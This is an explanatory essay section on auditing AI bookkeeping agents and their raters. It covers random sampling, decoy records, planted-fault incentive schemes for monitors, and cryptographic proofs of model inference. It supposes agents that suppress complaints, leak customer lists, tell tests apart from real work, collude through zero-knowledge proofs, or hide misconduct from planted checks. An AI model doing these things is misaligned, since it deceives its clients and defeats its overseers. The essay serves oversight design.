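Suppose the bookkeeping agent and its competitors have done 10,000 jobs. For 100 of those jobs, the clients tried to complain, but the agents that keep the ledger refused the complaints. The other 9,900 jobs have accurate ratings. The agency could check every entry on the ledger and find nothing wrong. Log witnesses wouldn't help, since they only confirm that nobody changed the entries the log accepted.

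If the agency instead picks 300 jobs from payment records and asks what happened to each, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missing complaints. Those records have to come from a source other than the ledger's keepers, such as banks, card companies or the blockchain that carried the payments. Even this misses jobs that agents paid for in other ways, for example by swapping services.

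The café's customers never paid the bookkeeping agent, so payment records don't identify them. The agency can find them through complaints to regulators, or by phoning a random sample of its clients' customers. Complaints can reveal a harm that no one was looking for, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because some victims never complain and some complaints are false.

The café owner could test for a stolen customer list even more cheaply by adding an invented customer whose email address she uses for nothing else. Companies that rent out mailing lists have long planted decoy names this way to catch misuse. If she gives the bookkeeping agent and the payroll agent different decoys, a message to one decoy's address points to the agent that leaked the list. She doesn't need an accountant or a rating for this, but it works only if the agents can't pick out the decoy and the buyer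 uses the list.

### Checking the accountant

An accountant can be lazy or corrupt too. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, analysed this problem with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If Ann pays Bob for reporting a shortage, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count either.

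To solve this, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortage, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is without counting the money, so he counts it.

The agency could plant faults in the books it sends to its accountants. Let t be the share of jobs with a planted fault, and e the cost of a proper check. The agency pays F for finding a planted fault and A for correctly reporting that an ordinary job is fine. An honest accountant expects to earn

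(1 − t)A + tF − e,

compared with (1 − t)A for always saying "fine" and tF for always saying "faulty". Honesty is at least as good as either if tF ≥ e and (1 − t)A ≥ e. If a check costs the accountant $50 in time and the agency plants faults in 5% of jobs, F has to be at least $1,000 and A at least $52.63. With faults in only 1% of jobs, F has to be at least $5,000. If there is a limit to what the agency can pay, it can't let tests become too rare.

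Under the deal as Rahman describes it, Bob would lose his wage if he reported a real shortage on a night when Ann took nothing. An agency that wants to hear about real faults should therefore also pay for any fault that a second accountant confirms.

Organisations already use tests like this. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to airport inspectors' X-ray screens, and that police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers handed them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, the work occasionally includes images whose quality is already known.

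For this to work, the agency must choose the tests itself and keep them secret from the accountants. In Rahman's model, a worker who knows about a test could tip off the monitor. Some payment schemes remove the worker's reason to volunteer the information, but with only one worker, no scheme can stop the monitor from buying it. So the agents that keep the ledger should not learn which cafés are fictitious. The planted books also have to look real, because language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary work.

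The agency must also control the money, but it shouldn't keep what it withholds, just as the judges who rule on deposits shouldn't. Unpaid prizes could go to victims instead.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a rater

Accountants are expensive partly because they have to reconstruct what happened. Sometimes the bookkeeping agent can supply evidence that anyone can check without trusting the agent or its raters.

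| Evidence | What it shows | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment receipt | Money moved from one account to another | Almost nothing | Who controls the accounts, and whether the work was good |
| Re-execution | The same program and inputs give the same output | About the same as doing the job again | Whether the inputs were true |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on a secure chip | A little extra computing | Flaws in the chip or the program |
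| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation produced the output, without revealing private data | Much more than the computation itself | Everything outside that computation |
| Machine-checked proof | A program or design always has a stated property | High at first, then low | Properties nobody thought to state |

Re-execution is difficult with language models. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that ordinary models use rounded arithmetic, whose results depend on details such as how many requests the server handles together. One changed word can change every later word, so an honest second run may not match the first. The checker also needs a copy of the model. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, one honest provider is enough if several providers re-run the job and a referee settles disputes.

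Secure chips avoid the second run, but the client has to trust the manufacturer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, wants AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA to standardise their attestation reports, which would make it easier to check agents running on different hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the manufacturer. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of its model, then proves that this model produced the answer from the given input. Xia and colleagues report that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but generating one for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes nearly 15 minutes. Lighter methods reduce the provider's work by checking less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider reveals values along one path through the network instead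 of proving every step, which cuts its work on a 7-billion-parameter model from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds.

Full proofs are also getting cheaper. Solberg's system proves a 4,096-token exchange (a token is a word or part of a word) with a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. If a bookkeeping job uses ten cents' worth of computing, proving all of it would cost roughly $4 to $5, more than the bookkeeping agent's profit. But the computation can be repeated exactly, so the agency could wait until the jobs are done and ask for proofs of a random 10%, which would bring the average cost under 50 cents a job.

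This proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, so it applies only if the provider serves that version to its clients. The whole-number version picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time, but for the newer models Solberg tried, it scores within two percentage points of the original on two standard tests. The proof isn't zero-knowledge and gradually leaks the model's weights, so it suits models that are already public.

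FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with this one, does keep the weights secret. By default, each of its proofs checks a single token, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a complete one. Computers have checked the mathematical proof that its protocol is sound, using the language Lean, but its developers have only tested the programs that carry out the protocol, and the mathematical proof doesn't rule out bugs in those programs.

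None of this shows that the café's books are right. Even a perfect proof that a certain model classified an expense is not evidence that the expense belongs in that category. *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, by o1Labs, a company that develops zero-knowledge technology, concedes that you "can't cryptographically prove a judgment call". It recommends proving that agents stayed within limits, for example that they opened only authorised records or kept refunds below a maximum.

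Limits on what the bookkeeping agent can see or send are more useful to the café's customers than proofs about the model. If the agent doesn't need the customers' names, the café owner can withhold the list, so the agent can't sell it. If it does need them, a secure chip could run software that processes the list but can't send it out. A proof about the model's answer doesn't cover what the operator later does with a copy of the list.

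### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend cryptographic evidence to facts outside the computer. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a Cambridge-led collaboration, started in October with £2.4 million from the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA). CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes human auditors as too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

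*Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) gives the example of a steelmaker that wants to prove its steel is low-carbon without revealing its accounts. The steelmaker could prove that a list of transactions came from its bank, link each one to a digital invoice, and show that it bought renewable electricity and green hydrogen but no coke. Signed sensor readings and certificates could supply further facts. *Emission Impossible* (Man, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research, proposes such proofs for data centres' carbon emissions.

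The same approach could let the bookkeeping agent prove that every bank transaction appears in the café's books exactly once, without revealing the café's customers to an auditor. This would catch missing or invented bank entries in the books, but not unrecorded cash sales or misclassified expenses.

Proving that something didn't happen is much harder. The steelmaker's bank records prove that it bought no coke only if it has no other account, and Kleppmann notes that it would also have to prove it isn't reselling another producer's steel. Likewise, the bookkeeping agent's operator could show a bank statement with no payment from a data broker while taking the money somewhere else. CCTI aims to do without trusted intermediaries, but these proofs still rely on banks, certifiers and sensor makers. Those parties are more likely to be independent than the agent's fellow traders, so relying on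 them is still an improvement.

CCTI is part of a programme of nearly £50 million. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme also supports work on watermarks in robots' movements, data from manufacturing, and "self-proving" models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) says that agents must be able to give their users reports that the users can inspect and verify. Such reports would matter most to the café owner, but ARIA expects the programme to focus mostly on how agents negotiate and design secure protocols.

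ARIA also warns that agents skilled in cryptography might use it to collude against humans. For instance, a rating ring could use zero-knowledge proofs to confirm that each member had paid its bribes while hiding the payments from everyone else.

### Work that humans can't judge well

Gao and colleagues assume that trusted evaluations are noisy but unbiased, and that careful raters agree with these evaluations more than careless raters do. This is reasonable for an expense claim. But the accountant's judgment may be little better than a guess when the work is an unusual tax structure or code written by a more capable agent.

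Noise alone makes more checking necessary. If accountants are right only 60% of the time, an honest rater agrees with them on 56% of jobs, only slightly more than the 50% for a careless one. With the same $3.70 prize, Δ falls from $1 to 22 cents, and the necessary check rate rises from 10% to 45%. If accountants are right only 50% of the time, no check rate is enough.

Bias is worse, because every additional check strengthens the incentive to rate the wrong thing. Suppose the accountant struggles with the tax question and is swayed by presentation, so that the verdict is correct 60% of the time but matches the tidiness of the spreadsheet 75% of the time. Raters who look only at tidiness then expect $2.78 from a check, compared with $2.07 for honest raters. As the agency added checks, it would see raters and accountants agree more often, and could easily mistake this for progress.

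Planted errors avoid part of this problem, because whoever plants an error knows it is there even if an accountant would struggle to find it. The agency can therefore measure whether its accountants and the raters notice errors of that kind. But people can plant only the errors they think of, and a capable agent may make mistakes or hide misconduct in ways that don't resemble any of them.

Sometimes the agency can wait for a better answer. If the tax office examines a return two years later, its finding is better evidence than the accountant's opinion at the time. But the agency would have to hold back part of the raters' pay until then, and waiting doesn't help when the harm can't be undone.

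Humans can also ask for work in a form that is easier to check than to produce. For example, an agent might find a complicated set of tax deductions that no accountant would have thought of, and cite the rule and invoice behind each one. The accountant can then check a random sample. This works if each step can be checked separately, but less well if the problem lies in how the steps fit together or in what the agent left out.

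The agency could also give the accountant an AI assistant. The assistant may find errors that a person would miss, but if it runs on the same model as the raters, it may miss the same errors they do and share their bias toward tidy spreadsheets. The agency should test it on planted errors and compare its verdicts with what the tax office eventually finds before using it to decide which raters to pay.
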